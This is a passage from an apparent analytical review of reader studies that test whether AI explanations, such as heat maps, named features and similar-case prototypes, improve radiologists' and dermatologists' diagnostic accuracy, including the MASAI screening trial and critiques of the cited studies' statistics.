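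Researchers may also add cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it makes only ten errors in 200 cases, and a single changed answer moves a reader's b by 10 points. More errors make b easier to measure, but they also change the average, so a researcher could make the same explanation look helpful, useless or harmful by choosing the cases. The persuasive explanation in the example raises the average by 3 points when p is 0.8, leaves it unchanged when p is 0.5 and lowers it by 2 points when p is 0.3.

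If the study reports a and b, a hospital can put its own p into the formula. With p at 0.95, the persuasive explanation would raise accuracy from 82.8% to 87.3%. This is only an estimate, because readers who see frequent errors may become warier of the AI, and a and b in the clinic would then differ from the study's values.

### Readers, order and questionnaires

In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (2025), Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues had two general radiologists and two trainees read 434 mammograms without AI and, at least six weeks later, with it. The average AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.806. It rose by 0.073 for one trainee and 0.040 for one radiologist, but fell slightly for the other two readers. In the abstract, they claim a significant improvement for all groups on every measure, but the p-values for the four readers together range from 0.140 to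 0.313, above the paper's own significance threshold of 0.05. Four readers are also too few to show how radiologists in general respond, however many mammograms they read.

The AI session always came second, after the readers had practised on the same images in the same format, and they may still have remembered some of what they saw six weeks earlier. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice or memory rather than the AI. In a crossover study, half the readings with AI come first and half come second, so practice affects both conditions about equally.

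Comparing two AI displays is harder, because readers may learn from the explanations. A radiologist who has seen the AI repeatedly mistake crossing tissue for distortion will still know this weeks later, when only the diagnosis is on the screen. The difference between the displays would then look smaller than it is. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each reader to one display, as Mishra and colleagues did, but they then need more readers because readers differ in skill.

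Asking doctors whether they trust the AI is easier than scoring their decisions, but it doesn't show whether an explanation improves those decisions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared participants' questionnaire answers with what they did. Ratings of their relationship with the AI, which included trust, rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.26) but also with over-reliance (0.22), and were almost unrelated to how much people learned. A display may therefore earn higher trust scores just because it is more persuasive.

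### What mammography studies have compared

The systematic review by Pesapane and colleagues shows how rarely anyone has tested explanations on readers. The team searched five databases for work published up to mid-January 2026 and found 14 studies of explanation methods in mammography. They classified each by the strongest test it included:

| Strongest test of the explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
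| Examples that look plausible | 5 |
| Measurements on the study's own data | 7 |
| Tests on data from elsewhere | 2 |
| Effect on readers or clinical workflow | 0 |

Even good evidence of the first three kinds, such as the benchmark that checked which areas heat maps highlight, cannot show what a radiologist would do with the explanation. The review counted no experiments that tested this, but it excluded conference papers and preprints, so it could have missed some. Its list also omits a 2023 mammography experiment that showed explanations to radiologists.

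Reader studies of AI help in general are easier to find. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization*, tested a multi-view network with ten readers, two of them trainees with no experience of diagnosing mammograms. The network marks suspicious areas in small patches of each image, uses these marks to score the two views of a breast, and averages the scores. Its interface outlines the suspicious area in red and gives a probability of cancer, but does not name a margin, shape or type of calcification.

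The readers judged 1,302 breasts, half with the AI and half without, then swapped the halves after a four-week break. Their average AUROC rose from 0.870 without the AI to 0.888 with it (p = 0.001). All ten readers improved, by between 0.003 and 0.047, but only five improved significantly. This design is better than one with a fixed order and four readers, but 49% of the breasts had cancer, so the study does not show how the readers would perform in screening.

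The study compares unaided reading with the complete AI display, so it cannot isolate the effect of the red outline, let alone that of named features. It also doesn't separate persuasion from better judgement. The network was right about 1,155 breasts (p = 0.887) and wrong about 147 (105 missed cancers and 42 false alarms), but Tan and colleagues don't report the readers' accuracy separately for those 147. Because the network was usually right, a 5-point rise in agreement with it, equal for its right and wrong answers, would by itself raise accuracy by almost 4 points.

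With the AI's help, the readers judged 73.0% to 88.4% of the breasts correctly, while the AI alone judged 88.7% correctly. Even the best reader would have scored slightly higher by copying the AI. The readers also agreed with each other more often when they used the AI, as one would expect if they were all relying on the same advice, whether or not it was right.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help in breast screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Commercial software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read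 those scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious places on the image and gave each a score from 1 to 98. Readers could see the risk score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of the reading. They were also supposed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table also includes counts from Hernström and colleagues and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

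| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as missed, so in the AI group it is 338 out of 420. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but the 12% reduction that Lund University reports could be due to chance.

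None of this is evidence for or against feature explanations, because the software did not display any. In an example from Hernström and colleagues, the software circled a cancer 5 millimetres across and scored it at 84. Their caption describes the cancer as a small spiculated mass, but the software showed the radiologist only the circle and the score.

The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. The AI and standard groups differed in how many radiologists read each woman's images, whether those radiologists saw risk scores and marks, and whether a very high score called for recall. Any of these differences could have contributed to the extra cancers found. The 16 radiologists also knew which group they were reading. Each rolled a die before a session to choose the group, which kept the better readers from all ending up in one group, but they could have applied anything they learned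 from the AI's marks when reading the standard group's images.

To test whether showing features helps, a trial would have to give every radiologist the same scores and marks, then add the named findings for a random half of the examinations. Adding the findings would probably have a smaller effect than the whole AI system, and MASAI, with about 53,000 women in each group, could not determine even the system's effect on interval cancers. A reader study using examinations with known diagnoses could compare the two displays with far fewer women, as long as it included enough of the AI's errors to measure b.

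## What happened when breast radiologists were shown features?

Breast-imaging experiments have seldom shown doctors named findings such as "spiculated margin". Most have used heat maps, bar charts, probabilities, tumour outlines or similar past cases. The closest tests of named findings are more than thirty years old, and the radiologists in those tests supplied the findings themselves.

### When the radiologist rated the features

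In 1988, Getty and colleagues tried to give general radiologists some of the skill of specialists. Six mammography specialists at a university hospital helped draw up a checklist of features that distinguish malignant from benign abnormalities. They rated these features in 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and a statistical program used the ratings to calculate a weight for each feature. Six general radiologists from community hospitals then read 118 other cases in their usual way. Months later, they read the same cases again with the checklist. They rated each feature, saw the probability of cancer that the computer calculated from their ratings, and then gave their own opinion.

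The arrangement resembles a concept bottleneck model in which a person, rather than a neural network, identifies the features in the image. The radiologist knew which evidence the probability was based on because she had supplied it. But the computer never analysed the image, so it could not point out features she had missed.

| Reading | AUROC |
|---|---|
| General radiologists, usual method | 0.81 |
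| General radiologists with the checklist and probability | 0.87 |
| Computer alone, using the general radiologists' ratings | 0.85 |
| Specialists with the checklist, on other cases | 0.87 |

The general radiologists found 67% of the cancers unaided and 80% with the aids, at a cut-off where they wrongly suspected cancer in 20% of benign cases. They also did slightly better than the computer did with their ratings, so they probably used something in the images that the list left out.

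The checklist made the radiologists consider every feature, whereas readers may otherwise stop after noticing a few obvious ones. The computer also weighed the ratings more consistently than a person would. The radiologists received both aids together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They also always did the aided reading second.

D'Orsi, Getty and colleagues (1992), in *Reading and decision aids for improved accuracy and standardization of mammographic diagnosis*, built their checklist by interviewing five experts, refining the list with perceptual tests, holding a meeting to agree on names and scales, and having the experts rate 150 mammograms to set the weights. Six other radiologists then read a different set of mammograms, first without the aids and later with them. The aids raised sensitivity by about 5 percentage points with specificity fixed at 85%, and raised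 specificity by about the same amount with sensitivity fixed at 85%. The gain was about 15 points on the more difficult cases.

Swets, Getty and Pickett (1991), in *Enhancing and evaluating diagnostic accuracy*, point out that the measured benefit of an aid can depend on how hard the cases are. The aid raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.72 on the 56 hardest of their 146 cases, but by only 0.02 on the whole set. A reader study of mostly easy cases could therefore suggest that features make little difference.

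These studies date from the era of film mammograms. They suggest that radiologists read more accurately when they assess features deliberately and get help weighing them. A display like MVMT's requires less of the radiologist, who can glance at the words "spiculated mass" without examining the margin.

### Ninety-two radiologists and a simulated AI

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. This is the mammography experiment missing from the review by Pesapane and colleagues. About a third of the 92 radiologists came from Europe and the rest from Iran. They all read the same 15 examinations online, in the same order, and chose a BI-RADS category from 1 to 5 for each breast, making 30 decisions each and 2,760 in total.

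The radiologists believed that a real AI was helping them, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 gave the correct category, six were off by one category and two were off by two. Four of the eight wrong suggestions were too high and four were too low, and no examination had more than one wrong suggestion.

The correct category came from the original clinical reports, not a biopsy, and another experienced reader confirmed it. A "right" answer in this experiment therefore means agreement with other radiologists.

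The explanations were made by hand too. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps, using red for a high probability of malignant tissue, yellow for a low probability and green for none. The radiologist also rated six attributes of each case from −3 (suggesting a benign finding) to 3 (suggesting a malignant one). Three of these, the shape, margin and density of a mass, are features that radiologists use. The others were the woman's age, her genetic predisposition and the uniformity of the X-ray detector, which concerns image quality.

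A bar chart showed how much each attribute had supposedly influenced the suggestion. A radiologist could see from a long bar for "margin" that the margin counted towards cancer, but this is vaguer than the word "spiculated" and harder to compare with the image.

The radiologists were divided at random into seven groups, an average of 13 in each. Three groups compared the explanations:

| Group | Suggestion | Heat map | Attributes |
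|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | No | No |
| Partial explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other four groups had both explanations. Before they started, one group watched a video about the potential of medical AI, one about its pitfalls, one about both, and one watched no video. So only about 40 of the 92 radiologists took part in the comparison of explanations.

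### How far did they follow the suggestions?

The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy formula combines these figures:

accuracy = (22/30 × 78%) + (8/30 × 28%) = 64.7%

This matches the reported accuracy of 64%, apart from rounding. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 73%. If an explanation had raised accuracy on the wrong suggestions from 28% to 38%, overall accuracy would have risen by only 2.7 points.

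The 50-point gap does not measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the right and wrong suggestions were for different breasts. The breasts with wrong suggestions may have been harder to categorize, and no group read the 15 examinations without an AI. The radiologists left the suggestion unopened in 16% of examinations, and 61% of their decisions in those cases were right, compared with 65% when they opened it. This isn't a fair comparison either, because they chose which suggestions to skip.

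The direction of the errors is better evidence that the suggestions had an effect. When a suggestion was too low, 73% of the radiologists' decisions were also too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. Averaged over the eight wrong suggestions, about 66% of decisions erred in the same direction as the suggestion, 28% were correct, and about 6% erred in the opposite direction. If the breasts had simply been hard to judge, the errors would probably have been more evenly divided. The average error was also largest for the two breasts whose suggestions were off by two categories.

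Radiologists who opened a wrong suggestion and still chose the correct category averaged 89 seconds on the examination, compared with 79 seconds overall. However, 70% of the decisions that differed from the suggestion were wrong.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic errors between the three explanation groups. The videos made no significant difference either.

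### The features that few radiologists opened

Where heat maps were available, radiologists opened them in 83% of cases. They looked at the attributes for more than two seconds in only 9%. The result for the full-explanation group is therefore weak evidence on whether showing features helps.

The researchers suggest that heat maps are closer to how radiologists think and take less effort to understand. But the layout may also have mattered. The heat map had its own button, whereas the attribute chart appeared only when the radiologist held the mouse over a field above the "submit" button, and it closed after 10 seconds. The researchers added the time limit so that nobody could leave the chart open without paying attention to it, which made the record of use more reliable but the chart less convenient.

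Low use would have hidden even a large benefit. If a radiologist looked at the attributes in 9% of cases and doing so raised her accuracy in those cases by 20 points, her overall accuracy would rise by only 1.8 points (0.09 × 20).

The groups were far too small to detect that. A group of thirteen radiologists makes 390 decisions. Even if these were all independent, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 7 points between two such groups (using a 95% interval). For the eight wrong suggestions, each group would have made only about 104 decisions, so the gap could be about 12 points. The study could have missed a useful effect even if every radiologist had studied the attributes.

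The measure of error may also have hidden differences. When the researchers compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the average errors were 0.06 and 0.05 of a category, respectively. More than a third of all decisions were wrong, so the averages could be this small only if categories that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. If the researchers compared the explanation groups the same way, groups with quite different accuracy could have had the same average error.

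The experiment is more informative about heat maps, because the radiologists used them. In 52% of examinations they opened the heat map first and the suggestion afterwards, so they probably used the map more to decide where to look than to check the suggestion. The maps were also unusually good, because a senior radiologist had marked the area most likely to look abnormal, whereas real heat maps often highlight the wrong place. The experiment found no significant difference, which makes a large benefit from heat maps less likely, but the groups were so small that a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

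Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also report a strong association between how often radiologists opened the attributes and how accurate they were. This could mean that the attributes helped, or that careful radiologists opened more of everything. Radiologists were also more accurate when they spent longer than average on an examination.

Such an association could arise even if the attributes had no effect. In an invented example, half the radiologists are careful, choose the correct category 75% of the time and open the attributes in 16% of cases. The other half are hurried, are right 55% of the time and open the attributes in 2% of cases. Average use is then 9%, as in the experiment. Careful radiologists do most of the opening, so accuracy is 73% in cases where the attributes were opened and 64% in the rest. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by displaying the attributes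 automatically in a random half of the cases.

The choice of readers also limits the results. More than half of the radiologists read fewer than 10 mammograms a week, and 71% had never used AI or earlier computer-aided detection software. They worked on their own computers, where fine calcifications may have been harder to see than on a clinical monitor. Specialists who read mammograms all day might ignore the attributes even more often, or they might be better at spotting one that doesn't fit the image.

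### Probabilities and tumour locations on ultrasound

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) displayed explanations automatically, so low use was less of a problem. Their paper, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested 28 American clinicians: 17 radiologists, 5 oncologists and 6 people in other roles related to breast cancer diagnosis. One passage calls the images mammograms, but the AI was trained on 780 ultrasound images. A companion paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), appears to cover the same experiment and states that the participants read ultrasound.

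The clinicians classified each image as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without help, then ten more at each of four later stages. The explanations were probabilities and tumour locations, so the experiment did not test named features. The accuracy figures below come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Stage | What the clinicians saw beside the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
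| 1 | Nothing | Lower than with AI |
| 2 | The AI's answer | 73.6% |
| 3 | The answer and a probability for each diagnosis | 74.1% |
| 4 | The same, plus the tumour's estimated location | 66.3% |
| 5 | The same, plus areas of high and low confidence in the location | 66.8% |

Unlike many reader studies, this one includes a condition in which readers saw only the AI's answer. Adding probabilities made almost no difference. Compared with the answer alone, accuracy was 7.3 points lower when the display also showed the location (p = 0.005) and 6.8 points lower when it distinguished areas of high and low confidence (p = 0.009).

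The fixed order makes it hard to blame the explanations. Everyone saw the most detailed displays last, when they had already read at least 30 images and may have been tired. The images at those stages may also have been harder.

Even a slight difference between the sets of images could affect the clinicians' accuracy. The AI was right about 81% of images overall, but the number it gets right in a random set of ten typically varies by more than one. In the simulated-AI experiment, radiologists' accuracy was 50 points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If the gap were similar for these clinicians, one more wrong suggestion among ten images would lower their accuracy by 5 points, and two more would lower it by 10. That could account for the whole decline if all the clinicians saw the same ten images at each stage. Separate accuracy figures for the AI's right and wrong suggestions would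 help to test this explanation, but Rezaeian and colleagues do not report them.

With the most detailed display, the clinicians also took about 55% longer per image than with the answer alone, agreed with the AI less often and found its suggestions harder to understand. Their trust did not change significantly between displays. In the 2025 paper, they reported significantly more stress with the first display that included the location, but not with the more detailed one. Fatigue or harder images could also have contributed to these results.

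The 2025 paper also claims that clinicians relied too heavily on the AI when it displayed a confidence of 90% or more. The figures behind this claim look wrong. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower at high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower at low confidence (p = 0.675) than for images shown without a confidence score.

The two p-values for accuracy can both be correct only if the low-confidence estimate is about 30 times as uncertain as the high-confidence one. For trust, agreement and reading time, the two estimates are about equally uncertain. Swapping the p-values for accuracy would make the accuracy estimates about equally uncertain too.

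The significant result would then be the lower accuracy at low confidence. This would not be evidence of over-reliance, because the AI may have had low confidence on the same images that people found difficult.

### Similar cases with a score for each

MUP-Net (Multimodal Ultrasound Prototype Network) explains its diagnoses with past cases. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), nine radiologists judged lesions first alone and then with MUP-Net's help.

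The network analyses three kinds of ultrasound image: an ordinary greyscale image, colour Doppler, which shows blood flow, and elastography, which shows how stiff the tissue is. For each kind, it learns ten prototypes, which are parts of training images from lesions that doctors had biopsied. The network compares parts of a new image with each prototype and calculates a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

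Here d is the squared distance between the network's internal descriptions of the two parts, and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is about 2.4 if d is 0.1 and about 0.4 if d is 2. The network averages the highest similarities for each prototype, multiplies the average by a weight, and combines the results for all 30 prototypes into a probability of cancer. A strong match with a malignant prototype usually raises this probability, while a match with a benign one lowers it.

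The researchers chose only fairly typical cases as prototypes. For the greyscale and Doppler images, they took benign prototypes from BI-RADS categories 3 and 4A, and malignant ones from 4C and 5. For elastography, where pressure from the operator's hand can distort the image, they used only categories 3 and 5.

For each lesion, the radiologists saw the probability of cancer, six prototypes and a score for how much each prototype contributed to that probability. The scores come from the diagnostic calculation itself, so they reflect it more faithfully than a written explanation added afterwards. But like other displays of similar cases, this one does not show why the network rated two lesions as alike.

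The nine radiologists judged 120 lesions, half of them malignant. They gave each lesion a BI-RADS category and had to choose between "benign" and "malignant". They could change their answers after seeing the system's output. Accuracy in the table refers to the benign-or-malignant choice, and the biopsy columns count every lesion in category 4A or above. Each cell gives the result without the system and then with it.

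| Years of experience | Accuracy | Benign lesions sent for biopsy | Cancers sent for biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 85.0% → 85.0% | 36.7% → 33.3% | 96.7% → 95.0% |
| 13 | 84.2% → 84.2% | 53.3% → 56.7% | 100% → 100% |
| 10 | 73.3% → 80.8% | 71.7% → 71.7% | 100% → 100% |
| 5 | 75.0% → 80.8% | 41.7% → 36.7% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| 3 | 79.1% → 82.5% | 88.3% → 83.3% | 100% → 100% |
| 3 | 70.0% → 75.8% | 56.7% → 43.3% | 95.0% → 95.0% |
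| 2 | 70.8% → 77.5% | 70.0% → 53.3% | 98.3% → 98.3% |
| 1 | 63.3% → 75.8% | 36.7% → 31.7% | 71.7% → 78.3% |
| 1 | 62.5% → 65.8% | 40.0% → 43.3% | 73.3% → 86.7% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.5 points for the three junior radiologists, who had no more than two years of experience, and by 2.5 points for the three senior ones, who had at least ten. The whole senior gain came from one person, who had started at 73.3%, well below the other two. Initial accuracy may matter as much as years of experience, because someone who is already as accurate as the system has less to gain from following it.

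Of the two least experienced radiologists, one would have sent 4 more of the 60 cancers for biopsy and the other 8 more. One of them would also have sent 2 more benign lesions. Yan and colleagues write that eight of the nine radiologists recommended more biopsies for cancers, but their own figures show an increase for three, no change for five and a decrease for one.

The radiologists may have improved by agreeing with the system more often, not by judging the lesions better. In the full test set, the system detected 75.2% of cancers and cleared 91.8% of benign lesions. If it did equally well on these 120 lesions, it classified 83.5% of them correctly. The nine radiologists gained an average of 5 percentage points, which is what they would have gained by agreeing with the system 7.5 percentage points more often, regardless of whether it was right. Even with its help, seven of the nine would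 have done better by copying its answers.

To find out what the prototypes added, Yan and colleagues ran an additional test in which the screen showed only the probability of cancer. They report that the radiologists made better assessments when they also saw the prototypes and contribution scores. This is the right comparison, and the result favours explanations, but the article itself gives no figures for it. It also does not specify whether the same readers saw both displays or in what order, so memory or practice could have affected the result.

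The researchers also argue that prototypes can protect radiologists when the system is wrong. On a questionnaire, most of the radiologists rejected the predicted probability and the contribution scores in such cases, although they still considered the prototypes similar to the new lesion. This suggests they noticed something was wrong. But the article does not report their accuracy on these lesions separately, so it does not show whether the prototypes helped them avoid the system's errors.

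The radiologists' questionnaire answers were poor predictors of who benefited. The radiologist with 13 years of experience approved of the system's overall prediction in 98.3% of cases and the one with 18 years in 10.8%, but neither became more accurate at telling benign lesions from malignant ones.

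## Do explanations help doctors reading other medical images?

Dermatologists have tested explanations that name visible features more directly than breast radiologists have. Like breast radiologists, they share a vocabulary of visible signs, and an AI can list those signs beside its diagnosis. Most explainable systems for skin cancer explain their answers with images instead. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on such systems, of which 17 used images and eight used concepts familiar to dermatologists.

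### Named features for skin lesions

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and early melanoma can look much like a harmless mole, or nevus. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that tells the two apart on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier held against the skin. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images with the features that supported each diagnosis. The melanoma features include thick branched lines, white lines, and black dots near the edge of the lesion. A single pattern in a single colour suggests a mole.

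The system predicts each feature first, then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two from the melanoma list. It is a concept bottleneck model with a very simple formula. If it displays exactly two melanoma features and the doctor can see that one of them is absent, the system's own rule no longer supports the diagnosis. The bottleneck did not measurably reduce accuracy here. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, compared with 80% for a similar network without features.

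The experiment had three phases and 116 clinicians. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI (for the 109 in that comparison), 72.3% with the AI's answer, and 73.2% when the screen also named the features and outlined them on the image. The answer clearly helped (p < 0.0001), but the features added only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Between the second and third phases, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

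The clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw the features (79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%; p = 0.009). On images the AI got wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). If the AI was right on about 80% of the images, agreement with its right answers rose by only about 2 points. The results show no sign that the features helped clinicians catch errors, and the features may have made the errors a little more convincing.

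The features raised clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses from about 7.5 to 7.8 and their average trust in the AI from about 6.7 to 7.0. Each is an increase of roughly 3.5%, much smaller than the 12% for confidence and 18% for trust that Chanda and colleagues report.

The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage changes for each image. Suppose one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2. The average rating is still 3, but the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. The increases in confidence and trust are statistically convincing, but each is only about a quarter of a point. The clinicians also saw the same images in the second and third phases, always with the features last, so familiarity with the cases could explain some of the added confidence.

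In the third phase, the screen also showed how certain the system was. The clinicians trusted confident and uncertain predictions about equally, with trust averaging 6.95 and 6.96 respectively. Kyono and colleagues suggested that radiologists could concentrate on the features a network is unsure of. That depends on doctors responding to stated uncertainty, which these clinicians hardly did.

The clinicians also disagreed widely about the features themselves. The researchers scored the overlap between two lists of features from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For the same lesion, the overlap averaged 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. A doctor who sees a feature she would not have chosen has little reason to conclude that the AI is wrong, because a colleague's list would differ from hers about as much.

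### A second test, with eye tracking

A follow-up experiment gave a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that it could also learn from images without feature labels. The features therefore no longer determine the diagnosis, which makes the design more like MVMT's. The screen showed only the explanation the system was most confident about, whereas the earlier version showed every feature it predicted.

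Seventy-six dermatologists judged 16 lesions each, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's answer alone and then with the answer and its explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or slightly less than one extra correct judgment for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the features helped more this time. The AI was more accurate (86.5%, up from 81%), the screen was less crowded, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust after every lesion. Practice may also have helped, because the explanation again came second. The researchers cite studies in which physicians remembered few of the medical images they had seen, but practice can help even someone who has forgotten the images.

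Results from the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device allow a rough check of whether the explanation simply persuaded them to agree with the AI. They made 400 judgements with each display. With the explanation, they agreed with the AI 13 more times (355 instead of 342) and were correct about 9 more times. Because there were only two possible answers, each extra agreement added a correct judgement if the AI was right and removed one if it was wrong. About 11 of the 13 extra agreements must therefore have been with right answers and 2 with wrong ones. The split would be almost the same if the dermatologists had just agreed more often with an AI that is right 86.5% of the time, regardless of whether it was right in each case.

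The gain in this group was not significant on its own (p = 0.31). The other 51 dermatologists, whom the researchers tracked by webcam, gained 3.2 points. Their agreement with the AI hardly changed, which would suggest that persuasion did not cause the gain, but the agreement figures cover fewer than half of their judgements.

The dermatologists at least seemed to look at the explanations. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped at 16.7 points on average with the explanation and 14.2 without it. When they disagreed, the averages were 22.7 and 19.6. At about 0.3 seconds per stop, the explanation added no more than about a second of looking.

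### Named features for lung nodules

The closest test of named features in radiology used lung CT scans. Radiologists check these scans for nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, and judge them partly by their size, their edges and how solid they look. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, asked 20 radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals to read seven scans. For each scan, the participants recorded the nodules, the probability of cancer and their follow-up advice, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers.

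Every participant saw where the AI had found nodules, whether it classified each one as benign or malignant, and how confident it was. Half of them also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. Two expert radiologists had added these features by hand, but the participants believed that they came from the AI. The features were therefore about as accurate as possible, but they had no connection with the AI's classification.

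Trust fell in the group that saw the features (p = 0.02) but not in the other group, and the two changes differed significantly (p = 0.03). Some radiologists had noticed that nodules with similar features received different predictions. This is close to what Kyono and colleagues hoped for, since the radiologists questioned a system whose features and diagnoses did not fit together. Ewals and colleagues note that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the model may have performed inconsistently.

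The loss of trust had no detectable effect on decisions. Across both groups, the radiologists changed the number of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, the probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12, with no significant difference between the two displays. The study was designed to detect a large difference, such as 30% of assessments changed against 10%, so it could have missed a smaller one. The follow-up advice was correct in 94 of the 140 assessments before the radiologists saw the AI's output and in 100 afterwards, but the paper does not give separate figures for the two displays.

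### Heat maps, boxes and arrows on chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 113 American radiologists to see either an AI's score alone or the same score with a heat map. Each saw only one display, so practice with the other cannot explain the result. All read the same 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. The score ran from 0 to 100, and a value below 90 meant the AI suspected a lesion.

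Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map, a gain of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. By these figures, radiologists reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 lesion-free X-rays without the heat map and on about 10 with it.

Unlike most of the mammography experiments, this one reports separate results for the AI's right and wrong answers:

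| AI's answer | Radiologists correct, score alone | Radiologists correct, score with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI was right on about 45 of the 50 images. With these figures, the accuracy formula gives an increase from 70.9% to 79.0%, or about 8 points. Balanced accuracy rose by less because it gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much weight as the 43 without. Most of the increase looks like persuasion. Agreement with the AI rose by 9.4 points overall, and if it had risen equally for right and wrong answers, that alone would have raised accuracy by 7.5 points.

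In Senoner and colleagues' other experiment, 48 factory workers looked for faults in electronic circuit boards. Heat maps raised the share of wrong AI predictions that the workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%, whereas radiologists overruled a smaller share with heat maps than without. The paper's discussion says that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but this was true only of the factory workers. They may have found the highlighted spots easier to check. A worker can see whether a component is missing, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may start to look like a lesion once a patch of colour covers it.

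Marks on the image can also be more persuasive than other kinds of explanation. In an online experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI that was right about six of them. One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation.

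When the AI was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference chance could easily explain. Physicians also accepted the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether or not it was right. No group saw the diagnosis without an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether boxes are better than no explanation or example images are worse than none.

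Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without marks on the image. They showed chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training than radiologists. Every case came with written findings and a diagnosis, and about half also had arrows pointing to the relevant area. The experiment therefore tests what arrows add to the written findings.

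The advice was always correct, and the researchers counted a physician's answer as correct if it agreed with the advice. The results therefore show how readily physicians accept correct advice, but not how they would respond to wrong advice. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-specialists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120).

Gaube and colleagues conclude that mainly non-specialists benefit, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. The difference between them is about 2.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.5 inferred from the p-values, so it could easily be chance. The radiologists also had less room to improve, because they were already correct in most cases without arrows. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help them considerably too.

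### Written explanations from a language model

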